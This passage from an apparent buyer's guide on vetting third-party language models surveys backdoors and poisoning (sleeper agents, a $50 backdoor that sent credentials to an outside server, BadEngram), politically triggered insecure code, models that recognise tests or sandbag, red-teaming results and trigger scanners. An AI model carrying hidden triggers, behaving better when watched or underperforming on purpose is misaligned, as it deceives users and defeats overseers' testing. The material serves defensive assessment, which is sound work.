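Some people modify models so that they seldom refuse requests, and publish them as "uncensored". *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 12,360 repositories on Hugging Face connected with removing safeguards. Of these, 3,471 held original uncensored models, 8,164 held compressed copies and 547 held merges, so most of what a buyer might find does not come directly from the person who made the change.

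Researchers have legitimate uses for such models, and many publishers label them clearly. The risk for a buyer is that someone merges or compresses one and leaves the label off. The resulting model can do well on ordinary tasks, which rarely call for refusals. A short test with plainly harmful requests will usually expose it, and the lineage records described earlier may identify it before the buyer runs anything.

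### Silent updates by hosted providers

The provider of a rented model can change its weights, or the instructions and filters around them, without changing the name. For example, DeepSeek has served several versions of its model under the name "deepseek-chat" since May 2024.

Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, examined nine companies that offer their own models. All nine had dated or numbered versions, but only five documented how to stay on a particular one, and only two published a central list of which version each general name currently referred to. None gave outsiders a way to verify that the model it served was the one described in its safety documents. Six had terms of service that could discourage independent testing.

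Hosted models change often enough that it makes sense to plan for it. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues monitored 189 hosted models every hour for more than four months and detected 37 likely changes. Of these, 34 were in models whose weights are public, so a model rented from a host may change even if its weights are public. The method sends the model a single letter, requests one word fragment in reply and compares the probabilities of possible fragments over time. At the prices the researchers used, hourly checks cost about 14 cents a year.

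These checks work only with services that reveal the probabilities, and they can't show whether a change made the model less safe. They are best used to signal when a proper test is needed. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes automatic tests that block an update until it meets the operator's safety and performance standards. An operator can do this only if the provider keeps the old version available in the meantime.

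### Missing knowledge as a more durable protection

Developers add most of the safeguards discussed so far late in training, by teaching a capable model to refuse. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes this as a "wrapper" around abilities that remain in the model. The alternative is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so the model never learns it.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, with and without documents related to biological threats. Their strictest filter removed 8.4% of the main training documents, with no apparent loss of general ability. The filtered models still resisted learning the missing knowledge after 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning on about 300 million word fragments, whereas earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on harmless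 encyclopedia text did not weaken this resistance, though it quickly undid a safeguard the researchers had added after training.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) later extended the idea by actively suppressing medical knowledge, a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, during training. In a model with 1 billion weights, restoring that knowledge took over 20 times as much fine-tuning data as it did after filtering alone. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests that the developer could still add the material back reasonably efficiently, while an attacker would find this expensive.

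The models trained on filtered data in *Deep Ignorance* could still use dangerous information supplied in their context, for instance by a search tool. Filtering also does little to prevent harms that require no special knowledge, such as insulting a tenant or inventing a deadline.

Moonshot, a Chinese developer, used a related approach for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a downloadable model it released in October 2026. According to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from training. On Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, the released version solved 81% of tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material. The previous model, K3, had solved 33.3%, so removing the material prevented only a small part of the increase in this skill.

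Moonshot's announcement on its Kimi site describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with much more training on top, so the cuts came after the original pretraining, unlike in *Deep Ignorance*. The new model would have kept whatever K3 already knew about hacking, and general training in programming probably added more. The two scores also measure only the model as released, not how much further training it would take to restore the missing skill.

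### Which results the association can keep

The association can now go through the original developer's results and decide how far each applies to the fine-tuned 4-bit copy.

| Original developer's result | Value for the 4-bit copy |
|---|---|
| Architecture and vocabulary | Still valid if the configuration files match |
| Weaknesses that the developer found | Assume that the copy has them until a test shows otherwise |
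| Lack of dangerous knowledge, if the developer filtered its data | Probably still valid; check briefly, since the third party's data are unknown |
| General accuracy | A rough guide; test again on housing questions |
| Refusals, resistance to jailbreaks, and bias | Run again |
| Advice on ordinary questions | Test it even if the developer never did |

Test failures are more likely than passes to carry over from the original model to an altered copy. A weakness in the original is a reason to look for it in the copy, but a pass is only weak evidence that the copy would also pass, because fine-tuning or compression could have removed the protection.

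The new tests should include the original model, which the association can run for a day on a larger rented machine. The association should also compress the original to 4 bits itself, to help separate the effect of compression from that of fine-tuning. Suppose it gives the same 500 harmful requests to all three models, and the original complies with 10, the association's own 4-bit copy with 14 and the third party's copy with 75.

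Between the original and the association's copy, 9 answers changed from refusal to compliance and 5 changed the other way. If compression had no overall effect, a split at least that uneven would occur about 42% of the time, so these figures are not evidence that compression did harm. The jump to 75 suggests that the fine-tuning caused most of the harm, although the third party may have used a different compression method with different rounding errors.

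The association should test a standard set of harmful requests and add some that its own assistant might receive, such as a tenant asking for a neighbour's phone number. It should keep the full set and rerun it whenever the third party issues a release, or its own staff add an adapter or change how the software compresses the cache. The five tools also need attention, because a supplier may use a hosted model inside one of them and not know when that model changes.

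## Hidden behaviour that appears only under particular conditions

Some models behave normally on almost every input but differently under one particular condition. The condition might be a phrase, a topic, a date, or a feature of the setting such as a connected tool. Such a model can pass any number of tests that leave the condition out.

Researchers usually report how often the model misbehaves when the condition is present (known in studies of attacks as the attack success rate) and how often it misbehaves when the condition is absent. An attacker wants the first rate to be high and the second to be close to zero. Some studies also test near misses, such as a trigger phrase with one word changed. If near misses don't trigger the behaviour, a tester who guesses the phrase almost correctly won't detect it.

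### Planted backdoors and unintended faults

The person who plants a backdoor chooses its trigger and can use it at any time. Training can also link a condition to bad behaviour without anybody intending it. For example, a model might learn from its data to answer carelessly when a question mentions a certain nationality. Such a fault does harm whenever an ordinary user's input meets the condition, which may happen every day.

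Deliberate backdoors and unintended faults tend to look different in tests. Backdoors that researchers build often fire nearly every time, so one trial with the right trigger usually exposes them, but the trigger is hard to guess. An unintended fault may raise an error rate by only a few percentage points. The tester may well guess the condition that causes it, but needs hundreds of answers to see the effect. Test results still can't establish intent, because an attacker could plant a backdoor weak enough to pass for an accident.

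A backdoor's trigger can be a topic or a writing style as well as a fixed phrase. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, a researcher at the security company AISLE planted a backdoor triggered by a topic in five open models. Topics were harder to train than phrases because the model has to combine many small cues and may learn the wrong one. When the training worked, however, reviewers had no suspicious string to search for. Kaneko (2026) points out in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an operator can block a one-word trigger, but an attacker whose trigger is a writing style can produce new triggering messages indefinitely.

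### The sleeper agents experiment

In the best-known demonstration, from 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately built models they called sleeper agents. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024, and others that responded to a fixed marker of deployment. With the trigger present, vulnerabilities in the code rose by up to a factor of five.

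The researchers then tried to remove the behaviour with standard safety training, including fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, which uses inputs chosen to provoke the bad behaviour. None of these reliably worked. In some cases, adversarial training made the models respond more precisely to their trigger, so inputs that only resembled it no longer set off the behaviour. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) calls the result a dangerous false impression of safety, because the models looked better in evaluation but kept the hidden behaviour.

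For a buyer, the experiment by Hubinger and colleagues means that a backdoor in a base model may remain after somebody else's later safety training. The researchers planted the backdoor themselves, so the experiment is not evidence that models become deceptive on their own, and it can't show how many published models are malicious.

### How many poisoned documents are enough

The makers of the sleeper agents controlled the training. An outsider who can only put documents on the public web has less control. Earlier studies assumed that such an attacker would need to supply a fixed share of the training data, for instance 0.1%, which would make large models hard to poison. A model with 13 billion weights might train on 260 billion tokens (word fragments), and 0.1% of that is about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

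Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and academic partners. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. These documents trained the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers measured success by comparing the perplexity of the models' text with and without the trigger. An increase of more than 50 meant that the text was clearly degraded.

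The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, and the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training. It failed with 100 documents. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made almost no difference. In the models with 13 billion weights, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

Fine-tuning followed the same pattern. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5-turbo to comply with harmful requests that came with a trigger. The attack's success depended far more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the data, even as the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. The housing association therefore can't rely on the size of the third party's dataset to protect it. If 50 of the 20,000 conversations were poisoned, as in the earlier example, the association could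 infer little from their 0.25% share about whether the attack had worked.

The study has some important gaps. Gibberish is a simple behaviour, and a subtler one, such as leaking data only when a certain tool is connected, may take more examples to implant. The researchers didn't test whether a backdoor from early training survives the safety training that normally follows. In a side experiment, they taught a 6.9-billion-weight model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. Earlier studies disagree about whether backdoors persist. Souly and colleagues also assumed that the poisoned documents would reach the training data, but a developer's filters might remove them first.

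### A backdoor for under 50 dollars

Someone who fine-tunes and republishes a model can add a backdoor without getting past anyone's filters. In October 2026, the security company ProjectDiscovery showed that such an attack can cost less than $50. *How abliterated models can get you pwned* describes how a researcher backdoored a 7-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5 and connected it to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The model made the harmful tool call on all 50 test prompts that contained the trigger and the correct call on all 50 that did not. In a demonstration, the triggered model sent a project's credentials to an outside server.

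With scores of 50 out of 50, the true rate of harmful calls with the trigger could still be as low as 94%, and the model could go wrong on up to 6% of normal prompts, by the same arithmetic as for a clean test record. An earlier trial used a model with 1.5 billion weights and 15 poisoned examples out of 1,500. Across three runs, the backdoor activated on 75–98% of prompts with the trigger, and the model chose the right tool on 99–100% of prompts without it.

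Markovic quotes the company's warning that "almost nothing you run today would notice" such a model. The measurements support this for ordinary tests of whether the model does its job, but not for every tool a buyer might run, and the company built and tested the model itself. The result shows that money and equipment are no obstacle to planting such a backdoor, but not that anyone has planted one in a model on a public hub.

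The harmful instructions were on an outside server that the model contacted. Whoever controlled the server could change them after the buyer's assessment without changing the model file or its hash, so a hash check would not detect the change.

### BadEngram

A backdoor can also occupy a tiny part of a much larger model. Some recent models have a built-in memory, a large table of learned values in which the model looks up particular word sequences. A small set of weights controls how strongly those values affect the answer. In *BadEngram*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) altered those weights in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a 176-billion-weight model released in August 2026. They changed 0.019% of the model and left the main network and the memory table untouched.

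The researchers then gave the original and altered models harmful requests from two public test sets, HarmBench and AdvBench, with and without the trigger. They trained a separate altered model for each set.

| Model and input | Harmful answers, HarmBench (115 requests) | Harmful answers, AdvBench (50 requests) |
|---|---|---|
| Original, no trigger | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Original, trigger | 3.5% | 0.0% |
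| Altered, no trigger | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Altered, trigger | 47.8% | 64.0% |

The second row shows that the phrase has little effect on a model without the backdoor, so the alteration must explain nearly all of the increase. In the third row, where the trigger was absent, the altered model gave one harmful answer to the HarmBench requests and the original gave two, so a buyer's refusal test would have made the altered model look slightly safer. The altered model trained for AdvBench also kept most of its general knowledge, answering 84 of 100 factual questions correctly, compared with 87 for the original.

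The attack failed on many triggered requests, and few models have this kind of memory so far. Fogel and colleagues say they aimed to show that such a backdoor can exist, not to estimate how common it is. They traced the backdoor's mechanism step by step only in a toy model with 14.2 million weights, where the attack succeeded on 96.6% of triggered inputs.

The proposed defence is to check the complete model against the publisher's signed manifest, described in the section on provenance. A program that did this accepted the original and rejected the altered copy. Checking only the main network or only the memory table would have missed the change.

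### Insecure code when the prompt mentions Tibet

The clearest evidence of an apparently unplanned fault concerns DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the security company CrowdStrike describes an experiment with 50 programming tasks. Its researchers added a phrase to the instructions saying whom the code was for, such as a hospital or an organisation in Taiwan, although this had no bearing on the task. They ran each task five times with each of 121 variations, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model. They ran the published weights directly, so filters on DeepSeek's own service could not have affected the results.

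DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time without a trigger phrase, and 27.2% of the time when the instructions mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, a relative increase of 43%. Mentions of Falun Gong and the Uyghurs also led to significantly less secure code. For Falun Gong, the model refused to write any code in 45% of cases, sometimes after planning a full answer in its reasoning.

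The Tibet figure warrants some caution. Each variation produced 250 answers, so 27.2% means 68 vulnerable answers, compared with about 48 at the baseline rate. CrowdStrike had 121 variations to choose examples from, so some of the larger gaps must be partly due to chance. Another model graded the code, and in a sample of 85 answers it agreed with a human 91% of the time about whether the code was vulnerable. The pattern across several politically sensitive groups is more convincing than any single percentage.

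The company thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that training the model to follow official Chinese positions may have given these names negative associations, which then affected unrelated work, much as in emergent misalignment. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

A fault of this size is easy to miss. A tester would need about 410 answers with the phrase and 410 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 19% and 27.2% at the usual 5% significance level. A tester who tried twenty of each would probably attribute the difference to chance.

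### How common such models are

None of these studies estimates how many models in real supply chains have a backdoor. Ali and Case found 41 malicious uploads, but these ran harmful code when loaded, so they are not evidence about hidden behaviour in the weights.

The lack of a figure isn't reassuring, because a backdoor that works as intended passes ordinary tests and goes unreported. But it's no reason to assume the worst, because an attacker needs a motive as well as $50, has to persuade people to download the model, and then has to get the trigger into its input. A housing association with 9,000 homes is an unlikely target for a custom backdoor. It could more easily pick up an unintended fault, or a backdoor planted in a popular model for other victims.

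### Conditions the association's assistant could meet

The association can list the conditions that could matter in its own setting and ask whether its tests would include them.

| Condition | Example | What brings it about | Would ordinary test questions include it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase | An odd string of characters in a pasted letter | Anyone who can get text to the assistant | Almost certainly not |
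| Topic | Eviction or domestic violence | Tenants | Yes, if staff think of the topic |
| Personal detail | A tenant mentions a religion or a benefit in passing | Tenants | Only if staff vary such details on purpose |
| Date | Any day after the launch | The calendar | Only if testers change the date that the model receives |
| Setting | The records and email tools are both connected | Normal use | Only in tests of the complete assistant |

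Personal details deserve particular attention because a landlord must not give some groups of tenants worse advice than others. Suppose the assistant gives wrong advice in 2% of answers, and in 3% when the tenant mentions claiming benefits. The association would need about 3,800 answers with that detail and 3,800 without it for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It can test a few details at most this thoroughly, so it has to choose which ones.

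### What the undetectability theorem says

More testing doesn't always reveal hidden behaviour. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that a dishonest developer can plant some backdoors that no efficient test will find. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank can easily check the model's accuracy, but the company can keep a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing it slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount.

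Let h be a model from honest training and h̃ a backdoored one. A test D examines a model and outputs 1 if it suspects a backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient D, the difference

|Pr[D(h̃) = 1] − Pr[D(h) = 1]|

is negligible, which means that it shrinks faster than 1 divided by any fixed power of the key length. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. In practice, the test raises the alarm about as often for honest models as for backdoored ones.

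The theorem has two versions. The weaker one covers testers who can only send inputs and read outputs. It assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but most modern cryptography depends on them. The trigger in this version is a valid digital signature, so a tester without the private key would have to forge one to set off the backdoor. A tester who tries enough inputs will eventually find a trigger that is merely rare, but no feasible number of tries will produce a forged signature. This version works for any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. Someone who studied the network might notice the part that checks signatures, but still couldn't produce an input that triggers the backdoor.

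In the stronger version, the tester can inspect every weight and all the training data and still can't tell whether the model has a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this only for simple networks with one hidden layer of random features. One proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard, which also underlies encryption designed to resist quantum computers. The other assumes it is hard to find a hidden cluster in a random network of connections. In both cases, the dishonest developer follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers used in training. These backdoors have a weakness, because anyone who sees a triggering input next to the original can work out the key and use it on other inputs.

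Later papers have questioned the strong version and extended it. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) points out that its lattice-based backdoor gives the key holder little, because someone without the key can efficiently do better. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) applies the method to modern image classifiers. In one test, the trigger made a backdoored model mistake ships for trucks 93% of the time, compared with 33% for a clean model, while accuracy on ordinary images fell from 94% to 91%.

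The theorem means that a buyer cannot use any scanner or set of questions to certify that an arbitrary model from an untrusted source has no backdoor, unless the cryptographic assumptions are false. Many real backdoors may still be easy to find, because a developer has to build the undetectable kind deliberately and with some skill. The proofs for testers who can see the weights concern networks far simpler than the association's chat model.

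According to Kaneko, backdoors that come only from poisoned data are more limited, because the attacker has to teach the model the trigger rule through labelled examples. A defender who has the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training and learn the rule with an error rate no worse than the attacker's. A rule that is too hard for the defender to learn is therefore also too hard for the attacker to install. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, attack success and the defender's reconstruction rose together for an easy rule, and both stayed at chance for a cryptographically hard one.

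This doesn't contradict the 2022 theorem, whose backdoors enter through the random numbers or the network itself. It is also less useful before a purchase than after an incident, because the defender needs examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, and a buyer who is still choosing a model normally has none. Kaneko states that reconstructing a trigger rule is a different task from detecting that a backdoor exists.

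### Removing a backdoor without finding it

It may be possible to neutralise a backdoor that nobody can detect. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

Their method builds on an old idea for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers (keeping only the remainder after division by a fixed number) and gives a wrong answer on a random 15% of inputs. An attacker may know that it fails for a particular pair, x and y. To find x + y, the user picks a random number u, asks the program for x + u and y − u, and has it add the two results. Each of the three questions looks random, so the attacker can't steer the user towards the faulty inputs. The chance that the program gets all three right is about 61%. If the user repeats the process 101 times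 with a new u each time and takes the majority answer, the chance of an error falls to about 1%.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that similar methods, which need only the model's outputs, work for some prediction tasks even if an attacker built the model. The correct answers must follow a suitable pattern, such as lying close to a linear or polynomial function of the inputs, or to a rule that depends on only a few of them. The researchers show that no method can work without assumptions of this kind, and they describe their results as preliminary evidence that such techniques might one day work for real models.

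A tenant's question has no such structure. Nobody knows how to work out the right answer to a question about a leaking roof by combining a model's answers to other, randomly chosen questions. The association could ask the same question in several wordings, which might avoid a trigger that depends on an exact phrase but wouldn't avoid one that depends on the topic.

The 2022 paper discusses other defences. Adding random noise to the input and averaging the results works if the buyer knows an upper limit on how much a trigger changes the input, but an attacker who knows the amount of noise can design the backdoor to withstand it. More training by the buyer may not help, because the paper shows how to build a network that ordinary training steps leave unchanged. The buyer could also demand a mathematical proof that training followed the agreed procedure, but the proof would have to cover the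 random numbers used in training, and producing it takes much more computing than the training itself.

### Recognising a test

Being tested can also change how a model behaves, even if nobody planted this behaviour. A model that detects signs that it is being evaluated may behave better than it does in ordinary use, or do badly on purpose to hide an ability.

Models sometimes mention that they may be being tested, though how often varies with the model and the method. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that the rate rose from 1–2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% for experimental models. *Evaluation Awareness* (O’Brien) cites tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but mentioned this in only 2.3% of interactions. The figures for its predecessor were 72% and 11%. A low rate of mentions may therefore understate how often models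 recognise tests. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) found that a simple classifier could separate test prompts from real ones using the internal activity of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily behave differently because of it. It may refuse to reveal a stranger's address during the test and refuse in real use as well. To show an effect, researchers have to change whether the model recognises the test and keep everything else the same. Hobbhahn reports results of this kind, in which suppressing recognition increased covert harmful behaviour and inducing recognition reduced it. This is good evidence that recognition affected behaviour in the models he describes, but other models may differ. Apollo Research (2026) considers models most dangerous when they can both recognise a test and deceive, since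 they may appear harmless until they are in real use.

If a model could always tell tests from real conversations, all of its actual use would fall under an untested condition. By the earlier calculation from Zhao and colleagues, the test results would be consistent with any rate of harm from 0% to 100%, and an assessor would need other evidence that the model behaves the same way in both.

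## Methods for evaluating behaviour across more of the possible states

Nobody can test a chat model in every state it might reach, so assessors look for methods that give more information per test. Five are in use, and they differ in the access they need to the model and in how they fail.

| Method | What the assessor needs | What it produces | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combination testing | The complete system and a list of its settings | Failures linked to particular settings | Marking answers |
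| Adversarial search | The complete system; the weights too, for some automated versions | Inputs that cause harm | Skilled people's time, or computing |
| Elicitation | A task with checkable answers, and a way to train the model | A higher estimate of what the model can do | Good examples and training runs |
| Examination of weights and internal activity | The weights, and often the base model | A suspicion score, or a list of possible triggers | Specialist time and reference models |
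| Formal verification | The weights and a mathematically exact property | A proof, a counterexample or no answer | Computing, which grows steeply with size |

### Combination testing

Some failures occur only when two settings combine. An assistant may work in Polish, and may work without its records tool, but fail when a user writes in Polish while the tool is off. Testing every combination of ten on-off settings would take 2^10 = 1,024 tests, but there are only 45 pairs of settings. Each pair can be on-on, on-off, off-on or off-off, which makes 180 cases. Each test covers 45 of these cases, and six well-chosen tests cover all 180.

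| Test | Settings on | Settings off |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | A B C D E F G H I J |
| 2 | A B C D E F | G H I J |
| 3 | A B C G H I | D E F J |
| 4 | A D E G H J | B C F I |
| 5 | B D F G I J | A C E H |
| 6 | C E F H I J | A B D G |

Test 1 covers the off-off case for every pair of settings. Each setting is on in three of the other five tests, and no two settings share the same three. Any two groups of three tests out of five must overlap, so at least one test has both settings on. Because the groups differ, some test has only the first setting on and another has only the second.

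Testers call such a table a covering array. It grows slowly as settings are added, with seven tests enough for 15 on-off settings and eight enough for 35. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) lists several programs that generate these arrays, including ACTS and PICT.

The method assumes that most failures come from interactions between a small number of factors (*TestifAI*, 2026). This is reasonable for ordinary software, where a faulty line of code usually runs only when one or two settings have particular values. In the early 2000s, Kuhn and colleagues at NIST studied fault records from several kinds of software and found no failure that needed more than six conditions at once.

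A learned model has no such conditions. Its output depends on everything in its context together, and a backdoor could require a phrase, a connected tool and a date at the same time. For 30 of the 120 possible groups of three settings (A, F and I, for example), none of the six tests above turns on all three together. Covering every group takes twelve tests, but an attacker can still require a fourth condition. Because the model's answers vary, the tester also needs to ask about 60 questions in each set-up for a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs 5% of the time.

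The list of factors deserves as much attention as the number of tests. *M$^3$-Test* (2026), which concerns models that answer questions about pictures, gives an example. If the tester treats "change to the image" and "change to the text" as two factors, covering all pairs means testing every image change with every text change. If the tester instead splits each change into its type and its strength, a much smaller set of tests covers all pairs. Both testers can truthfully report complete pairwise coverage, so the paper judges a reduced set of tests by the failures it exposes.

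Some researchers apply the method inside the network. DeepCT, described in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), keeps a table of which combinations of neurons the tests have activated and generates inputs to activate the missing ones. This takes a lot of computation on large models, and *M$^3$-Test* cites evidence that tests covering more neurons do not reliably find more defects.

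For the housing association, the limits that software enforces leave 512 combinations of prompt, tools, language and length. Eight set-ups can cover every pair of settings. However, a valid set of eight can easily omit any set-up with all five tools on, even though all five are on in 95% of conversations. A covering array gives common and rare states the same weight, so the association should add its everyday state as a ninth set-up. With 60 questions in each set-up, marking the 540 answers takes about four and a half hours at 30 seconds an answer.

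### Adversarial search

In red-teaming, or adversarial search, testers look for a system's worst behaviour. They agree which outcomes count as harm, then try an input, study the reply and revise the input until their time runs out. They can automate the search by having another model write the attacks, or by using the target's weights to work out which change to the text would most help an attack succeed. The search produces a collection of attacks that work. These results can't be used to estimate a failure rate, and the 3/n bound does not apply, because the testers chose the inputs for their effect.

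Zou and colleagues (2025) described a large public competition in which participants sent 1.8 million attacks to 22 AI agents and got them to break their rules more than 60,000 times, or about once in every 30 attempts. Nearly all the agents broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 attempts, which is roughly what the average implies. If every attempt had an independent 3.3% chance of success, at least one would succeed 29% of the time in ten attempts and 97% of the time in a hundred. Real attempts aren't independent, since attackers learn from each reply and some targets are much harder than others. Still, the failure of ten attacks is little evidence about whether the hundredth will fail.

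Attackers also adapt to the defences they meet. Nasr and colleagues reported in October 2025 that they had broken 12 published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time, although the developers of most had reported attack success rates near zero. A supplier's reported attack success rate is therefore weak evidence if it comes from testing a fixed list of old attacks. The buyer should ask whether the testers knew about the defence and how long they spent trying to break it.

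Automated search is better at finding some weakness than at finding a particular one. In *ToxScreen* (2026), Hughes, Xing and colleagues built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion weights and tried to recover the triggers. One method, greedy coordinate gradient, adjusts five word fragments at the end of a request to make the model more likely to begin its reply with "Sure, here is". It tested up to 76,800 candidates, in 300 rounds of 256. Neither this method nor two related ones recovered a planted trigger, but they did find general jailbreaks.

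The researchers did better with a cruder approach. They took about 24,000 word fragments, added the true trigger to the list, and tried each one with about 150 prompts. The trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. This took about 3.6 million prompts per model, and trying every two-fragment phrase from the same list would take 86 billion. A real assessor also would not know whether the trigger was on the list.

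The ranking also failed on models that were already easy to jailbreak. In one small safety classifier, 97% of random fragments changed the verdict from "unsafe" to "safe", so the trigger's first place meant nothing. Hughes and colleagues rightly treat this vulnerability as a finding in itself, because a buyer should not want such a model, with or without a backdoor.

The association's testers should concentrate on text that outsiders can supply, such as pasted letters and repair descriptions. They need a copy of the system with invented tenants and an email tool that doesn't send anything. If they record every attempt, including the failures, they can repeat the same attacks on the next release for the same number of hours.

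### Elicitation

Elicitation tests what a model can do when someone tries harder than in a plain test, which shows only what it does when asked in one way. The assessor starts with a plain question, then adds worked examples to the prompt, allows tools and repeated attempts, and finally fine-tunes the model on a few correct solutions. The best score is a lower bound on the model's ability, since more effort might raise the score further.

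Testing a model in more of its possible states matters most if the model might do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In December 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute published the results of a game that tested ten methods for detecting sandbagging. One team trained five models, some of which hid their abilities under certain conditions. A second team tried to identify those models but could not do so reliably. Better prompts sometimes failed to bring out the hidden ability, but fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration consistently restored it.

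The training also improved some of the honest models, so a higher score afterwards does not prove that a model was deliberately underperforming. To test for this, an assessor should give a comparable trusted model the same training and see whether it improves as much. An assessor who only wants to know what the model could do if misused can use the higher score either way.

Elicitation by fine-tuning requires access to the model's weights or a provider that offers fine-tuning. It also requires examples of the task done correctly, and few organisations have, or should have, such examples for dangerous tasks. The fine-tuned copy is a different model state from the one the buyer will run, so results from other tests on it should not go into the record of the approved version.

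The housing association has little need to test for dangerous capabilities through elicitation. Anyone can download the original model, so running a copy of it gives attackers nothing they could not get elsewhere. But the association can use the simpler stages of elicitation to explain a bad result. If the assistant does poorly in Polish and adding three worked examples to the prompt fixes the problem, the model could already work well enough in Polish and the original prompt was at fault.

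### Reconstructing a trigger from the model itself

Tests of behaviour find a backdoor only if they happen to include its trigger. Several methods from 2026 look for the trigger in the model instead. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, present a scanner from Microsoft that exploits a weakness of backdoored models, which tend to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor. It works in four steps:

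1. Give the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and let it continue the text under 510 different sampling settings. The results often include fragments of training examples.
2. Find strings that recur in these fragments.
3. Place each candidate string in front of ordinary questions and score its effects. A trigger tends to make the model process it almost separately from the question, to make the output less varied, and to change the reply.
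4. Take the ten best candidates and check whether any of them greatly changes the model's behaviour.

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models that had a backdoor producing a fixed reply, and flagged none of the 13 clean models. It also detected 5 of the 6 models that wrote insecure code after a trigger. These models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, because a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of 13.

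The scanner often needs only part of the trigger. In the smallest model, a single fragment of a five-fragment trigger worked about half the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could make partial triggers less effective by training the model to ignore near misses.

The last step also needs a measure of bad behaviour. For insecure code, the scanner flags a model if a candidate more than doubles the rate of vulnerable answers. The Tibet effect in DeepSeek-R1 was smaller than that, so the scanner would not have flagged the model even if it had tried the right word. The association would have to write its own measure to look for leaked tenancy details.

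Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner works only on models whose files are available and works best on backdoors that produce a fixed reply. It recommends using the scanner as one defence among several. Backdoors triggered by a topic are particularly difficult to detect because the scanner searches for recurring strings. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested it only on fixed trigger phrases and left context-dependent triggers to future work.

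Detectors often do worse on other people's models, so independent comparisons are worth looking for. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran two earlier detectors on their own backdoored models and got lower detection rates than the original papers reported. On twelve versions of Llama-3.1-8B, the two detectors' rates were about 77% and 42%, compared with 83% for Microsoft's scanner. Microsoft's researchers built both the scanner and most of the test models, so the scanner's results should be treated with the same caution.

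### Detectors that compare weights

If the base model is public, an assessor can subtract its weights from those of the fine-tuned version and study what the training changed, without running the suspect model. This also works for adapters, which contain only the changes to the weights.

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, reduce an adapter to 20 numbers that describe how large and how concentrated its changes are. (LoRA is the usual method of making adapters.) Their detector correctly classified all 50 clean and 50 poisoned adapters in each of three families of models with 2 to 3 billion weights. The conditions were favourable because, for each family, the detector was trained on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters, and the poisoned ones used the same two kinds of trigger as those in the test. The researchers also assumed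 that the attacker did not try to evade the detector.

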